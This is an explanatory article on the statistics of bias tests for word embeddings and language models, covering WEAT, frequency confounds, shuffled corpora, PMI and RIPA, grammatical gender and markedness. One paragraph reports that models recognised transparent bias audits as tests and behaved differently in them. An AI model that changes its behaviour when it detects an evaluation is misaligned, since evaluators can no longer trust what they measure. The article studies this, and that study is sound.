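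The size of steering vectors is another reason for caution. Shih and colleagues compared their function vectors with the natural difference between activations on prompts with correct examples and prompts with shuffled ones. The vectors were 77 times as long as this difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect. Copying in the natural activation at the same layer also did almost nothing, so the vectors weren't recreating the state the model normally reaches there. When they swapped the labels that stood for the answers, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones.

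Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the activations for one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. The result also changed when they changed the next move, whereas a vector that only promoted a particular answer would have given the same result for every move.

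## Removing word frequency from embedding association tests

Few studies of steering vectors control for word frequency, but research on word embeddings has measured its effects directly, because a difference in frequency can look like prejudice. Most of this work concerns the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT).

### The test in full

WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career and family words. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The association of a single target word w is

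s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic compares the two target sets:

S = sum of s over X − sum of s over Y

The effect size puts the difference on a standard scale:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words)

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) gives an example with four target words. The word "he" has cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 with the two words in A, and 0.2 and 0.1 with the two in B, so its association is s(he) = 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. The other associations are 0.3 for "man", −0.6 for "woman" and −0.3 for "she". The associations sum to 0.8 for the male words and −0.9 for the female words, so S = 0.8 − (−0.9) = 1.7. Their averages are 0.4 and −0.45, and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.444, so d =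 0.85 / 0.444 = 1.92, where the maximum is 2.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could produce such a difference. It divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and computes S for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a larger S than the real one. Four words allow six divisions, with S equal to 1.7, 0.5, 0.1, −0.1, −0.5 and −1.7. None exceeds 1.7, so the formula gives p = 0. The safer convention also counts the real division, which gives p = 1/6, so four words are too few to provide good evidence even though they can produce nearly the largest possible effect.

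Longer word lists make d less noisy, but it still needs to be compared with chance. When N target words are divided in half at random, d has a standard deviation of 2/√(N − 1), which is 1.15 for four words, 0.52 for 16 and 0.29 for 50. By convention, a d of 0.8 is a large effect, but with 16 words, about one random division in eight gives a d of at least 0.8 in either direction.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) point out in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that when each target set contains one word, the effect size d is always 2 or −2, the largest possible in either direction. They found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman".

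### What the original study claimed

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced WEAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They wanted to know whether embeddings learned from ordinary text reproduce the results of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. They concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". The 2016 draft, by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) and titled *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, reports these effects for GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text:

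| Target words | Attribute words | d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 |
| European American names, African American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | career, family | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | male, female | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | male, female | 1.24 |

A related score for 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of each occupation's workers who were women. All the experiments also gave significant results with word2vec embeddings trained on news.

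The draft leaves out African American names that were too rare in the web text to use, along with an equal number of European American names chosen at random. This kept the sets the same size but didn't make the remaining names equally common.

### How a rare name becomes "unpleasant"

Embeddings partly group words by how common they are. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) trained three kinds of embedding on English Wikipedia and measured the similarity of random word pairs. In all three, pairs of frequent words were more similar than pairs with any other combination of frequencies. In GloVe, words of similar frequency were close together across the whole frequency range.

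People also use positive words more often than negative ones. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, argue that the two tendencies together bring rare words closer to negative words. A rare name can then look unpleasant even if nobody has written anything unpleasant about people with that name.

Frequency alone can produce a large d, as a simple model shows. Suppose writers use two common and two rare names in the same way, and frequency adds 0.05 × f × g to each cosine. Here f is +1 for a common name and −1 for a rare one, while g measures how common an attribute word is and averages 0.4 for pleasant words and −0.4 for unpleasant ones. Each common name then has s = 0.05 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.04, and each rare name has s = −0.04. The difference between the sets is only 0.08, less than a tenth of the difference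 in the earlier example, but d = 0.08 / 0.04 = 2. d is large because it divides the difference by the spread among the target words, which here comes entirely from frequency.

The permutation test does not control for word frequency. If one set has 25 common names and the other has 25 rare ones, nearly every other way of dividing the 50 names mixes common and rare names and gives a smaller S, so the p-value is tiny. This correctly shows that the sets differ, but it does not show whether frequency is the cause.

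In this model, the false effect is proportional to the frequency difference between the target sets multiplied by the frequency difference between the attribute sets. Matching the frequencies of either pair would remove it. Real embeddings don't fit the model exactly, so it is safer to match both pairs, and to match their full frequency distributions rather than only their averages.

### Anti-Black scores across American regions

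van Loon and colleagues tested whether WEAT could measure regional prejudice. Their data were 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on a sample of tweets from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran WEAT on each copy with the original study's names and its pleasant and unpleasant words, repeated the process five times and averaged the scores.

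They compared the scores with five other measures for the same areas. The coefficients below are standardised, so those in the first row are ordinary correlations. The standard controls were poverty, population, density, education, share of rural households and region. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Controlling for | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
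|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All five correlations remained significant with the standard controls, but none did after controlling for a single variable, the share of name occurrences in an area's tweets that were Black names. Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains every correlation. WEAT gave higher anti-Black scores in areas where Black names were rare, which were mostly areas where few Black people lived.

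The signs of the correlations are also evidence against treating WEAT as a measure of prejudice. Areas with higher anti-Black scores had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation. This pattern would be unexpected if the scores measured prejudice, but they could instead reflect how few Black people live in an area.

The claim that name frequency explains every correlation is still a little too strong. The coefficient for implicit bias fell from 0.23 to 0.06, but the coefficient for segregation was −0.12 under all three sets of controls and only lost its significance. With 214 areas, a coefficient of 0.10 is also compatible with a true value of zero or of 0.20. Name frequency is also closely tied to the Black share of the population, so controlling for it could remove some real regional variation in prejudice that depends on who lives where.

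The main implication for the original WEAT results is that a high anti-Black score in the tests on race isn't evidence of prejudiced text unless the names have similar frequencies or the analysis controls for the difference. Van Loon and colleagues also cite Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), who found that WEAT bias against names unique to ethnic minorities was highly correlated with how often the names appeared.

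But the Twitter study didn't re-run the original tests. It compared small regional samples, while the original study used one enormous corpus. A confound that explains differences between regions may not explain the whole effect within a corpus. The results on flowers and gender also use different words, with different frequencies. The correlation of 0.90 with women's share of occupations could be an artefact only if the frequency of an occupation's name tracked its share of women very closely, which seems unlikely.

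### Shuffling the corpus

To isolate the effect of frequency, researchers can shuffle all the words in a corpus and train embeddings on the result. Every word keeps its frequency but loses its real neighbours. "Nurse" is then no more likely to appear near "she" than its frequency predicts, so any remaining bias is an artefact.

*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, which found that frequent words score as male in GloVe, also reports this test on five shuffled copies of Wikipedia. In the original text, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. The test used GloVe and skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), a version of word2vec. With both methods, male bias grew with word frequency in the shuffled text, and the effect was large for words with about 10,000 or more occurrences. Rare words scored as female in GloVe and slightly male in SGNS.

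Valentini and colleagues repeated the shuffling with FastText, a method that builds word vectors partly from pieces of words. They measured general word similarity, not gender bias, across 78 combinations of method and training settings. Similarity depended on frequency in every combination, so choosing better settings is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Changing the frequency of one word

Shuffling destroys all meaning, so it can't show how much frequency matters in ordinary text. Valentini and colleagues tested this by randomly deleting sentences that contained "he" until 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences of the word remained. The remaining sentences used "he" in the same ways as before, and "she" stayed at more than 3 million occurrences. They then scored 4,384 words by their similarity to "she" minus similarity to "he", and with a good measure these scores would have changed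 little as "he" became rarer.

| Method | Gender scores in shuffled text | Effect of making "he" rarer in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| SGNS | frequent words male, rare words slightly male | frequent words become more female, others change little |
| GloVe | frequent words male, rare words female | frequent words become more female, rare words more male |
| FastText | not tested | words of all frequencies become more female |
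| PMI (described below) | slightly male at all frequencies | not tested |

GloVe changed the most, and the ranking of individual words could reverse. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", while "lioness" tended to score as more male than "wrestler". In FastText, every frequency band scored as female on average. Deleting sentences also makes the vector for "he" noisier, but noise alone wouldn't push thousands of words in the same direction.

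Valentini and colleagues found that bias scores for ethnicity and affluence changed with word frequency in much the same way as those for gender. They compared "african" with "european" for ethnicity and "rich" with "poor" for affluence, and varied the number of occurrences of "european" and "poor" from 10,000 to 1 million by deleting or duplicating sentences.

These experiments measured the association of single words, s(w), and omitted WEAT's second step, which compares two target sets. That step cancels any shift that affects both sets equally, so much of FastText's general shift towards female would disappear from a WEAT score. GloVe's shift would remain if the words in one target set were more common than those in the other, as with the names in the Twitter study.

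### Measures that avoid the problem

One alternative skips embeddings and counts words directly. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. The gender bias of a word x is its PMI with the female words minus its PMI with the male words, which simplifies to

bias = log [P(x | female words) / P(x | male words)]

Here P(x | female words) is the probability that a word near a female word is x. Suppose "nurse" makes up 30 of the 10,000 words near female words and 10 of the 10,000 near male words. The bias is log(0.003 / 0.001) = log 3. If male words become ten times as common but writers use them in the same way, "nurse" makes up 100 of the 100,000 words near them, and the bias is still log 3.

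In both the original and the shuffled Wikipedia, the PMI measure showed no clear dependence on frequency. It leaned slightly towards male at all frequencies, even in the shuffled text, where the correct score is zero. Noise may explain part of this lean, because random variation lowers the average logarithm of a small count more than that of a large one, and counts near female words are smaller. However, this effect should fade for frequent words, and the lean didn't. A PMI score is therefore best compared with the score from shuffled text rather than zero.

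PMI is also noisy for rare words, and it counts only words that appear near each other. Embeddings can relate words through shared contexts too, so PMI may need longer word lists to find the same association.

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a measure that still uses embeddings, the relational inner product association (RIPA). They started from another way that word frequency can affect WEAT, through vector length. Earlier work found that a vector's squared length changes linearly with the logarithm of its word's frequency. If a word w occurs equally readily with attribute words x and y, an ideal embedding gives equal products w·x and w·y. But cosine similarity also divides by the vectors' lengths, so the two cosines differ if x and y have different lengths.

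For example, let w·x = w·y = 2, with lengths of 2 for w, 2 for x and 4 for y. The cosines are 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5 and 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25, so WEAT finds an association of 0.25 where there is none. RIPA divides only by the length of the difference between x and y:

RIPA = w·(x − y) / |x − y|

In this example, RIPA is (2 − 2) / |x − y| = 0. With several pairs of attribute words, RIPA uses the main direction of their differences. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, for SGNS under ideal conditions, RIPA with one pair is proportional to log [P(w | x) / P(w | y)], the same kind of ratio that the PMI measure uses.

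They used this result to compare gender associations in Wikipedia with those in SGNS embeddings trained on it. For 200 neutral words, the average strength of association was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the embeddings. For 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "architect", it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embeddings. Stereotyped words are therefore still associated with gender under a measure designed to remove the effect of vector length, and the embeddings strengthen that association.

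The proof assumes that the embeddings reproduce the corpus's co-occurrence statistics exactly. Real embeddings don't, since those trained on shuffled corpora still contain gender associations, and an exact embedding of random text would contain none. Computing RIPA on shuffled Wikipedia would directly test whether it avoids the frequency artefact in practice.

### Matched word lists and null models

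Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing attribute sets with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents before training until the frequencies balance, but they note that balancing many words at once is difficult. Word frequencies in gender tests can also be unbalanced, although Ethayarajh and colleagues had thought this was usually not a problem because male and female words come in pairs of roughly equal frequency. In Wikipedia, "boy" and "girl" have similar frequencies, with 124,000 and 142,000 occurrences, but "he" and "she" do not. The male list in the original study also contains "his", with 9.6 million occurrences, while the female list contains "hers", with 5,706.

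A practical way to check a WEAT result is:

1. Count each target and attribute word in the training text, or in a similar corpus if the original isn't available.
2. Match each word in X with a word of similar frequency in Y, and drop words that have no match. Do the same for A and B.
3. Recompute the test on the matched lists.
4. If the training text is available, shuffle it, retrain the embeddings several times and run the test with the full lists. This gives a floor for the effect of frequency, like the text-only floor for a probe.
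5. Compare the average difference in s between the target sets as well as d, which can reach 2 when the difference is tiny.

Matching names by frequency may remove most of the rare ones, leaving only the most common in the test. The shuffled floor may be too high, because Valentini and colleagues found that frequency separated words more strongly in shuffled text than in the original. A real score only slightly above the floor is therefore ambiguous, while one far above it is good evidence of an association in the text.

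Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak study random noise with a simpler null model, drawing every cosine from the same normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 0.08) so that there is no bias to find. One draw with 16 target words still gave an effect size (d) of 1.27 and a low p-value. They report that about 38% of such draws are at least as extreme, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their set-up, which should give about 1%, so the example doesn't show that effects of this size are common by chance.

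Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's other criticism, that WEAT averages over the attribute words before testing and so hides how much they differ, is more persuasive. They instead fit a Bayesian model to the individual word pairs and add neutral words for comparison. With the short word lists used in earlier studies, they usually found no strong reason to claim systematic bias. However, their null model doesn't include word frequencies, so a result that exceeds what it predicts could still be a frequency artefact. Building the null model from shuffled text would include them.

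### Grammatical gender

Grammatical gender is another formal confound. The word for "sun" is masculine in Spanish (*el sol*) but feminine in German (*die Sonne*). Masculine nouns appear with the same articles and adjective forms as words for men, so an embedding may place them close together regardless of what the nouns mean.

In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020) tested word embeddings from film and television subtitles in four languages. The usual test of male and female words against career and family words gave reliable effects in English (d = 1.6) and Dutch (d = 1.0), but not in German or Spanish. Testing the same male and female words against masculine and feminine nouns gave a d of 1.9 in both German and Spanish.

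They also built a crossed design, with five masculine and five feminine nouns each for career and family. Among masculine nouns, the difference between career and family words disappeared in both languages. Among feminine nouns, it was larger than in the usual test, and in German it was significant (d = 1.1, p = 0.04). A word list that doesn't control for grammatical gender could therefore hide or exaggerate a stereotype, depending on the gender of its nouns.

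The remedy tested was lemmatisation, which replaces each word with its dictionary form, so that the German articles *der* and *die* become the same word. This nearly eliminated the association between male words and masculine nouns. It also reduced the career and family effect in English and German. In English, however, lemmatisation turned "she" into "he" and so erased real information about whom the sentences described, which means the reduction there doesn't show that the effect was an artefact.

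Translating a word list can introduce the same confound. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found that nearly all the nouns in the Spanish version of the science and arts test were feminine, including *ciencia* (science) and *novela* (novel). The list also kept English names such as "Amy", which are uncommon in Spanish and suggest a higher social class. The researchers therefore rewrote the Spanish tests.

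"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" mainly tests whether WEAT scores predict bias in systems that use the embeddings. It reports no reliable correlation across hundreds of models for detecting hate speech or working out whom a pronoun refers to. Controlling for frequency and grammatical gender would make WEAT a better description of the embeddings, but users would still need to test the finished system for bias.

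### Contextual and commercial embeddings

Newer language models give a word a different vector in each sentence, so the test result also depends on the sentence around the word. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, put words into templates meant to be neutral, such as "This is a [doctor]", and ran association tests on either the vector for the whole sentence or the vector for the word within it. In the smaller version of GPT-2, a test of whether male names are closer than female names to words for competence gave opposite results for the same words and template, +0.52 with the sentence vector and −0.94 with the word vector.

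Another problem is that in many of these models, the vectors all point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) found in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* that random pairs of GPT-2 vectors had an average cosine of 0.997, which leaves little room for the cosine to reflect differences in meaning. They corrected this by whitening the vectors, which subtracts their average and rescales the space so that they vary equally in every direction. After whitening, the cosines in GPT-2 matched human judgements of word similarity much better.

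They ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven older models before and after the correction. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in the three tests of European American and African American names. In GloVe, the effect size for the first of these fell from d = 0.95 to 0.24, while the effect size for the test of male and female names with career and family words fell only from 1.72 to 1.63. The other two race tests remained significant in GloVe, and all three did in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

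This pattern would be expected if frequency had inflated the race tests. Valentini and colleagues found that the two directions along which SGNS vectors vary most are closely related to frequency, and whitening shrinks such directions. But Ono and colleagues didn't test frequency, and they say the cause of the pattern is unclear. Whitening also weakens the frequency direction without removing it, so it is no substitute for matched names. Ono and colleagues used a smaller GloVe model than the original study did, so the drop to 0.24 doesn't directly revise that study's result.

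Researchers now also apply WEAT to models that turn whole texts into vectors. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (September 2026) used it on two such models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. The targets were 20 job postings that stress qualities such as assertiveness and 20 that stress qualities such as caring for others. The study reports stereotypical associations with male and female words for both job titles and full descriptions. When full descriptions are the targets, the two sets should match in length, format and subject as well as in word frequency.

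*What is in a name?* (2025) compared short stories using embedding models from Google and OpenAI, and reports that text-embedding models can give shared names more weight than shared plots. A test that changes only the names in a text may therefore produce a large shift for reasons unrelated to race or gender. Outsiders can't shuffle a commercial model's training text and retrain it, but they can measure how far the text's vector moves when one name replaces another of the same group and similar frequency. Switching to a name from a different group should move the vector further than this before the shift is attributed to race or gender.

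## Checking bias tests for markedness

Matching word frequencies doesn't remove markedness. Even if "White" and "Black" were equally common in a model's training text, "White president" could be a stranger phrase than "Black president", because writers seldom mention a president's race when the president is White.

Suppose a corpus mentions White presidents 900 times and Black presidents 100 times, and writers state the president's race in 2% of the mentions of White presidents and 50% of the mentions of Black presidents. "White president" then occurs 18 times and "Black president" 50 times, even though the corpus mentions White presidents nine times as often. The other 932 mentions have no race word, and 882 of them (95%) refer to White presidents. A model could learn from this corpus both that a president is usually White and that "White president" is an unusual phrase.

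A phrase can be rare for reasons other than markedness. "Pacific Islander president" may be rare because few presidents have been Pacific Islanders, while "White president" is rare because writers leave out "White."

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) credit the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss with extending the linguistic concept of markedness beyond grammar in 1963, and the linguist Linda Waugh with applying it to gender and race in 1982.

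### Text about White people misread as negative

Kohankhaki and colleagues tested whether models assign a different sentiment to a sentence when its racial label changes. They filled templates from three datasets with words for six groups: American Indian, Asian, African American, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White.

| Dataset | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "It was a splendid show of [race] heritage." | positive, neutral or negative |
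| NS-Prompts | "A [race] cartoonist is a person who…" | always neutral |
| Regard | "[Person of a given race] was a pimp." | positive, neutral or negative |

They fine-tuned models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families to classify sentiment, using 11,855 labelled sentences from another dataset. For each group, they measured the false positive rate for negative sentiment, the share of positive and neutral sentences that a model labels negative. A group's gap is its rate minus the average rate of the six groups. They calculated a second gap for sentences wrongly labelled positive. A group looks disfavoured if its first gap is above zero and its second is below zero.

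By this standard, the models disfavoured White people. On the Amazon templates, most models mislabelled White sentences as negative significantly more often than average, and all of them mislabelled White sentences as positive significantly less often. On NS-Prompts, only the RoBERTa and Llama-2 models clearly mislabelled White sentences as negative more often than average, but every model again mislabelled them as positive less often than average. Many models showed a similar pattern on the Regard templates, with smaller differences from the average.

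Fine-tuning might have caused the pattern, so Kohankhaki and colleagues also prompted four base models to classify the Amazon sentences. Some prompts gave no examples, some gave nine, and some asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was only 43% to 72%, and the confidence intervals were wider, but nearly every combination of model and prompt gave above-average negative errors for both White and African American sentences.

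Because each gap is relative to the average, an artefact in one group changes the gaps of the others. Suppose the error rate is 22% for White sentences and 10% for each of the other five groups. The average is 12%, so the White gap is +10 points and every other group has a gap of −2, which makes those groups look slightly favoured. If the model were also biased against African Americans, the inflated White rate could hide that bias.

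### The proposed explanation

Kohankhaki and colleagues hypothesize that the errors come from a mismatch between templates naming White people and the text the models learned from, rather than from prejudice against White people. The January 2026 revision of their paper still leaves a direct test to future work. The experiments had no condition without a race word and didn't measure the probability the models assigned to each phrase.

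The supporting evidence is mostly indirect. Kohankhaki and colleagues note that GPT-3's sentiment scores were generally lower for White people than for other races when the text named the race. Gopher, a 2021 model, labelled texts about "Black", "White" and "Muslim" groups as toxic more often than others. These results suggest that the pattern is real, but they don't identify its cause. Kohankhaki and colleagues also cite two studies that identified groups without naming them in the text and found no such pattern. However, one studied chest X-rays and the other hate speech detection, so the studies differed in task as well as in how they identified groups.

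The hypothesis also leaves some results unexplained. If unfamiliar wording simply confused the models, both kinds of error should become more common, but sentences about White people were mislabelled as positive less often. Phrases about Pacific Islanders are probably also rare in training text, yet the paper reports no comparable pattern for them. Writers often state that someone is African American, so markedness can't easily explain the similar gaps for that group.

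Another possible explanation is that writers who do use the word "White" are often discussing racism. "White heritage", for example, may appear mainly in text by or about white nationalists. The models could then have learned to associate the word with negative text. This would explain why the errors lean towards negative, and why the negative gap was more consistent on the Amazon templates, which mention heritage, culture and stereotypes, than on descriptions of occupations. Markedness would still contribute, because it restricts the explicit label to these contexts.

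Blodgett and colleagues raised the problem of markedness in a 2021 critique of the bias benchmarks StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and WinoGender. They found poor definitions, logical failures, and sentences that are unnatural because they state a default. Kohankhaki and colleagues note that the critique didn't measure how much these unnatural sentences change the scores. The problem is especially direct when a benchmark compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, since stating a default can make a sentence less probable regardless of any stereotype.

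### Testing the explanation

A direct test needs several versions of each sentence:

1. Write the sentence without a race word, as in "The president gave a speech."
2. Add explicit labels, as in "The White president" and "The Black president".
3. Replace the labels with names or context that suggest each group.
4. Add a default that has nothing to do with race, as in "The right-handed president", and its marked counterpart, "The left-handed president".
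5. Measure the surprisal of each added label, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it at that point. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is about 10 bits.
6. Show the model one version at a time and count its errors.

The following counts are invented. They show how many of 1,000 neutral sentences in each version a model misreads as negative.

| Version (invented counts) | Default group | Marked group |
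|---|---|---|
| No race stated | 60 | 60 |
| Explicit label: White, Black | 150 | 104 |
| Name suggests: White, Black | 62 | 95 |
| Right-handed, left-handed | 140 | 75 |

The first row has one set of sentences, so its two counts are the same. With explicit labels, the model makes 46 more errors on sentences about White people than on those about Black people, but with names it makes 33 fewer. Replacing a name with a label adds 88 errors on sentences about White people and only 9 on those about Black people. "Right-handed" has a similar effect to "White", which supports the idea that stating a default causes errors. If the count for "right-handed" had stayed near 60, negative associations of the word "White" would be a better explanation.

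Surprisal gives a second check. Here are the same invented errors for the explicit labels, divided by how surprising the model found the label:

| Surprisal of the label (invented counts) | White sentences misread | Black sentences misread |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 200 (5%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| High | 140 of 800 (17.5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 104 of 1,000 (10.4%) |

Within each row of similar surprisal, the model makes more errors on Black sentences, as it did with names. In total, it makes more errors on White sentences only because most of them have high surprisal.

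*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tested whether improbable sentences were responsible for its bias scores. It sorted sentences by pseudo-perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a whole sentence, and calculated bias scores for RoBERTa-large as more sentences were included. The score was −0.77 for the full set and averaged −0.95 over the first four groups of sentences, so improbable sentences don't explain the result.

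Perplexity is an imperfect control because it also varies with spelling and with the use of rare names for a group. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) recommends standardising these terms first and reporting word frequencies alongside perplexity. Controlling for perplexity may also remove real bias. A model might assign "Black CEO" a low probability because it has learned a stereotype, and comparing only phrases of equal surprisal would then hide part of the stereotype's effect.

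### Names and context as alternatives

Names can signal race without the odd phrase "White cartoonist", but they have to suggest the intended group. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) started with the 1,000 most common first names in each racial category of voter records from six Southern US states. It then used text embeddings to score how much closer each name was to its own group than to the next closest group. It kept the 20 most distinctive male and 20 most distinctive female names for each of five groups, 200 in total. Distinctive names may be rare, so a test of markedness should also match names for frequency.

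Models may still fail to infer the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked models to guess a user's race from prompts containing cues that the user was Black. Names led LLaMA-3.1 to answer "Black" in 4.7% to 11.2% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 8.6% to 35.6%. Cues from the conversation's context did so in less than 2%. If a model treats two sets of names alike, it may only have failed to connect them with race. Asking the model to guess the group is a useful check, though an association can influence a model's answers even when the model doesn't state it.

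Explicit group labels can also strengthen an association. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) asked models to match words with names. The models associated words from Straattaal, a variety of Dutch, with names linked to a migration background, even when the prompt gave only the names. Stating the language varieties and ethnic backgrounds increased the bias, and the larger models came close to the maximum score.

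In other tasks, explicit labels hide differences in how models treat groups. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting aid. When the requests openly differed in race or gender, the median model gave everyone the same amount in every case. When the comparison was disguised, the differences were larger but still small. The models may have recognised the open comparisons as tests of bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found that models nearly always recognised transparent audits. Their tests of hiring, lending and medical triage changed only the applicant's name, and none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction.

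A difference between the label and name versions could therefore come from markedness, from a weak cue in the names, or from the model responding differently to text that looks like a test. The handedness sentences help separate these explanations because they state a default but don't resemble a test of racial bias. Showing only one version per prompt also makes the comparison harder to detect.

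### When markedness is the bias

Some studies deliberately measure markedness. *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* uses 1,968 sentences about "a person", each paired with eight versions that replace "a person" with a gendered word. The correct answer is always that the gendered version might be true but doesn't follow from the original. The table gives the average probability that a small model using GloVe embeddings assigned to the wrong answer, that the gendered version does follow.

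| Word in the second sentence | Probability of "follows" |
|---|---|
| he | 0.88 |
| she | 0.31 |
| man, guy, gentleman | 0.20 |
| woman, girl, lady | 0.04 |

The gap between male and female words is the bias the study was looking for. Much of the effect is specific to pronouns, perhaps because English writers have long used "he" for a person of unknown gender. Occupations show the same asymmetry. The probability was 0.34 for stereotypically male jobs such as engineer and 0.17 for stereotypically female ones such as nurse.

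Removing the difference between the genders isn't enough to fix the error. After one debiasing method, the probabilities for "he" and "she" were almost equal, at 0.82 and 0.81, but both were badly wrong. The study therefore reports both the distance between genders and the distance from the correct answer. For nouns, its own debiasing method reduced the distance from the correct answer by 26% compared with the best earlier method.

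*Marked Personas* looks for markedness in what models write. Cheng and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with instructions such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 descriptions covering five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. For each group, they looked for words significantly more common than in descriptions of the default groups, White people and men. For Asian women, a word had to distinguish the descriptions from both those of White people and those of men.

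This comparison can find stereotypes that look like compliments. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) repeated the analysis with other models and found words such as "resilience" and "strength" in descriptions of Black people, and "heritage" and "culture" in descriptions of non-White groups generally. A fixed list of stereotypes can be misleading. GPT-3.5's descriptions of White people contained more words from one list of Black stereotypes than its descriptions of Black people did.

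The default groups in *Marked Personas* aren't unmarked, however, because the prompts name them too. "Describe a White man" draws attention to race, and one resulting description begins with pale skin that reddens in the sun. Adding a prompt for "a person" would show what the model defaults to when the prompt names no group. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) gives two commercial image generators prompts without demographic instructions and estimates the gender, race and skin tone of the people in the images.

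Labels also account for part of the stereotyping. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found that a consistently smaller share of descriptions contained stereotyped words when prompts suggested the group through names, were presented as interviews, or both. The labels may have provoked stereotypes, or the models may have been less likely to recognise the group from a name.

Whether markedness is a confound depends on the claim. The difference between "he" and "she" is the evidence for a claim that a model assumes people are male. But researchers who claim that a model judges White people harshly need to rule out the possibility that the oddness of a phrase like "White cartoonist" explains the result. A claim about how a model judges a group should still hold when names or context identify that group, provided the model recognises it. Testing a claim about defaults requires a comparison with wording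 that states no group.

How much markedness matters also depends on the intended use. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) compares automated feedback on the same essays when the prompt describes the student differently, for example by race, gender or learning needs. If a school's software puts these labels in its prompts, their effect on the feedback reaches students, whatever its cause. The phrase "white cartoonist" is much less likely to occur in ordinary use, so errors on it matter mainly as possible evidence of how the model handles other text.

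### Positive and negative adjectives

Bias tests often compare traits such as "competent" and "incompetent", and one word in each of these pairs is also the default. "How tall is John?" doesn't suggest that John is tall, but "How short is John?" suggests that he is short. People are also more likely to take "not tall" to mean "fairly short" than to take "not short" to mean "fairly tall". One theory is that negative adjectives contain a hidden negation, which makes "not short" a kind of double negative. A test that replaces "competent" with "not incompetent" would therefore change the meaning as well as the wording.

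In *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused*, Hénot-Mortier (2024) used 107 pairs of adjectives to test whether language models share this asymmetry. One test compared "He is not tall. She too is short" with "He is not short. She too is tall." The second version should be more surprising, because "too" requires the two people to be alike. GPT-2, BERT and XLNet gave the expected result on average, but RoBERTa didn't.

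Looking at individual words made the result less convincing. If GPT-2 had inferred "short" from "not tall", the difference should have come from the second adjective, but it came from the first, where GPT-2 gave negative adjectives after "not" a lower probability than positive ones. In BERT, a difference appeared even at the pronoun "she", which is the same in both versions.

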